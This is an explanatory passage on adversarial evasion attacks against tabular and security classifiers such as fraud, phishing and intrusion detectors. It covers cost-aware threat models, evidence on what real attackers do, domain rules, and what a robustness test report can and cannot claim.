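A perturbation budget limits how far an altered record can be from the original, but an attacker cares about the money and effort needed to make the change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore replace distance with cost. In their example of a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone, changing the amount to $201 or the device to an iPhone has a cost, even though it is unclear whether either change is "imperceptible".

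In their version, the attacker looks for a possible record $x'$ that fools the classifier and satisfies

$$c(x,x')\le\epsilon,$$

where $c$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$ and $\epsilon$ is now a sum of money. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, which an ordinary distance can't express.

Distance and cost can even rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose the fraudster sends the extra payments to an accomplice, gets the money back, and loses only a fee of 1 euro per payment:

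| Altered record | L2 distance from (50, 45, 42) | Extra payments needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (57, 48, 42) | 7.6 | 1 | €1 |
| (57, 45, 42) | 7.0 | 5 | €5 |
| (50, 49.99, 42) | 5.0 | 1,497 | €1,497 |

The nearest record is by far the most expensive. A distance limit of 6 euros would allow only this attack and exclude the two that a fraudster might try.

Kireev and colleagues also include the attacker's gain $g$. The utility of an attack is $g(x')-c(x,x')$, and the attacker goes ahead only if this is at least some minimum $\tau$. If fooling the bank is worth 100 euros, the three attacks have utilities of 99, 95 and −1,397 euros. When every alteration of an account brings the same gain, the attacker can spend up to $g(x)-\tau$ on that account, so valuable accounts need protection against more expensive attacks.

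They tested the idea on Twitter bots, card payments and home loans. Their attack changes one column at a time, choosing the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per unit of cost. They report that a defence that treats all records as equally important can weaken a classifier against attackers who seek out valuable targets. Defences built around the attacker's utility worked well against both kinds of attacker.

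A defender may not know the attacker's costs, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one who pays more for the same changes. This is correct, though a very low estimate may lead the defender to guard against attacks that nobody could afford.

Their method also assumes that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each column. In the bank example, one payment changes both the largest payment and the average, so adding the column costs would count that payment twice. In their experiments, they avoided columns that depend on each other, so they did not test realistic costs combined with rules between columns.

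Kireev and colleagues go further and drop the requirement that the record's true class stay the same. They reason that an attacker who achieves their goal within budget is a threat either way. This makes little difference in fraud detection, where altering the record doesn't make the fraudster honest. It matters more in lending, where an applicant who gets a better job to qualify for a loan may have become a good risk, in which case the lender loses nothing by approving the loan.

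### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a phishing detector in operation. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old evasion techniques.

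A phishing contest in 2021 supports the same conclusion. Teams had to evade a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of total effort.

This is good evidence that attackers have easier options than training a generator, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A successful evasion may go unreported because the victim doesn't notice it. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, so the sample excludes any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Their case studies are also four or five years old.

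The classifier is often only one part of the defence. Facebook's spam detection, another of their case studies, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block attacks that rely on many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise object in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them within larger systems.

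Extra layers of defence can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose 70% of the attacks fool the bank's classifier, 20% get past a limit on unusual payments, and 50% get past a human reviewer. If these chances are independent, only $0.7\times0.2\times0.5=7\%$ get through all three. They may not be, since a record that looks normal to the classifier may also look normal to the reviewer.

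Classifiers also change over time. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring this. A generator trained against last month's model may do badly against this month's, but a tester can only find out by running the old attacks on the new model.

Attacks that take little effort can still do damage. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested phishing detectors against evasion attempts that real attackers would be more likely to make, and measured a drop in performance of 3% to 10%. That is modest compared with many laboratory success rates, but phishing is easy to repeat. If an extra 3% of a million malicious pages got through, that would be 30,000 pages.

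### Whether domain rules protect a classifier

Enforcing domain rules removes possible attacks and adds none, so with the same budget and an exhaustive search, it can only reduce the number of successful attacks. The dispute is about how many remain, and testers would have less to worry about if the rules alone made classifiers robust.

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that rules "do not appear to make a domain robust", but their 2021 study, discussed earlier, concluded that rules make classifiers more robust. The 2020 paper's attacks on two network traffic datasets fooled the classifiers more than 95% of the time, about as often as similar attacks on images. Even an attacker who could change only five randomly chosen columns succeeded about half of the time.

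The attack in the 2020 study took the rules into account whenever it chose a column to change. The main test in the 2021 study ran an ordinary attack and then tried to repair its output, which makes the attack less likely to succeed.

The 2020 rules were also easier to satisfy. They have the form "if the protocol is TCP, then each other column must take a value from its own permitted set". Rules of this form cannot require a flow's smallest packet to be at most as large as its average packet. Some of the successful examples may therefore have been impossible, and the 95% may be lower under a full list of rules.

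Later evidence favours the 2020 conclusion, because the stronger attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues overcame much of the protection reported in 2021. Domain rules provide some protection against attackers who ignore them, but a competent attacker will take them into account.

A defence by Simonetto and colleagues adds artificial rules to the data. It creates new yes-or-no columns from existing ones, so that real records always satisfy certain relations and an attacker who doesn't know about them will probably break them. Its protection therefore depends on the attacker not learning the rules. A 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues describes it as the only defence in the surveyed studies designed specifically for tables.

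### When an attack fails

A low success rate may only mean that the search was weak, as with the botnet detector that seemed robust until the search ran longer. If an attack fails on all of 300 randomly chosen accounts, the tester can be 95% confident that the same attack, with the same settings, would succeed on at most about 1% of similar accounts. This bound doesn't apply to any other attack, so a stronger one could succeed more often.

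*SpacePhish* calls some phishing detectors "immune" to its most realistic attacks because the drop in performance wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.22$). But a real drop can also fail to reach significance when the sample is too small.

A tester could in principle prove that a classifier is safe. Pierazzi and colleagues' first result is that no realistic attack exists if no valid record can fool the classifier. The tester would need a mathematical guarantee that covers every valid record, because a search can fail to find an attack that exists. The rules that define a valid record must also allow everything the attacker can do. A proof limited to a distance of 5 from (50, 45, 42) would not cover the fraudster's attack at 7.6.

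### What published attacks take into account

The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 53 studies that introduce attacks on tabular classifiers and related models. It records whether each study considered eight matters that affect practical use:

| Matter | Studies that considered it, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Success of the attack | 53 |
| Feasibility (the rules of the domain) | 44 |
| Suitable datasets | 30 |
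| Defences | 19 |
| Computing time, queries or other resources | 18 |
| Transfer to other models | 15 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Preserved meaning | 6 |

Although 44 studies considered feasibility, only 28 dealt with relations between columns, and only 13 also covered immutable columns and permitted ranges. Thirteen studies relied at least partly on indirect methods, most often a generative model meant to learn the relations from the data. Two of the 11 studies that considered plausibility did so only by rounding values that should be whole numbers and keeping values within their ranges.

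Some of the counts are low because of the review's scope. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that alter the real object before software turns it into a table, and those attacks are the most likely to address plausibility and preserved meaning. The counts therefore describe research on altered records and don't show that security researchers in general neglect these questions.

Nearly all the studies also measure success only by error rates. The reviewers name one exception, a credit-scoring study that measured how much money the bank lost. Apruzzese and colleagues found much the same in 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of human work.

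Some datasets have no plausible attacker. One such dataset in the review contains measurements of iris flowers. It can help check that an algorithm works, but it can't indicate a level of threat.

### What a test report may claim

For the invented test, a tester could write: "With full access to the classifier and an L2 budget of 8 euros, one generator with a repair layer found valid adversarial examples for 700 of 1,000 fraudulent accounts." The table lists other claims a reader might draw from the same result.

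| Claim | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| At least 70% of these accounts have a valid adversarial example within the budget | Yes, if the rules are correct and the checker ran on the final, rounded records |
| An outsider would succeed on 70% of the accounts | No. This needs a transfer test or an attack that only queries the classifier |
| Fraudsters could carry out attacks on 70% of the accounts | No. The tester has to build real accounts from a sample of the records |
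| The other 300 accounts are safe | No. A longer search or a different attack might succeed on them |
| This classifier is safer than one with a success rate of 80% | Only if both tests used the same accounts, rules, budget, access and search effort |
| 70% of future fraud will get through | No. This depends on what fraudsters choose to do and on the bank's other defences |
| The bank will lose a certain amount of money | No. This also needs the number of attempts and the loss from each success |
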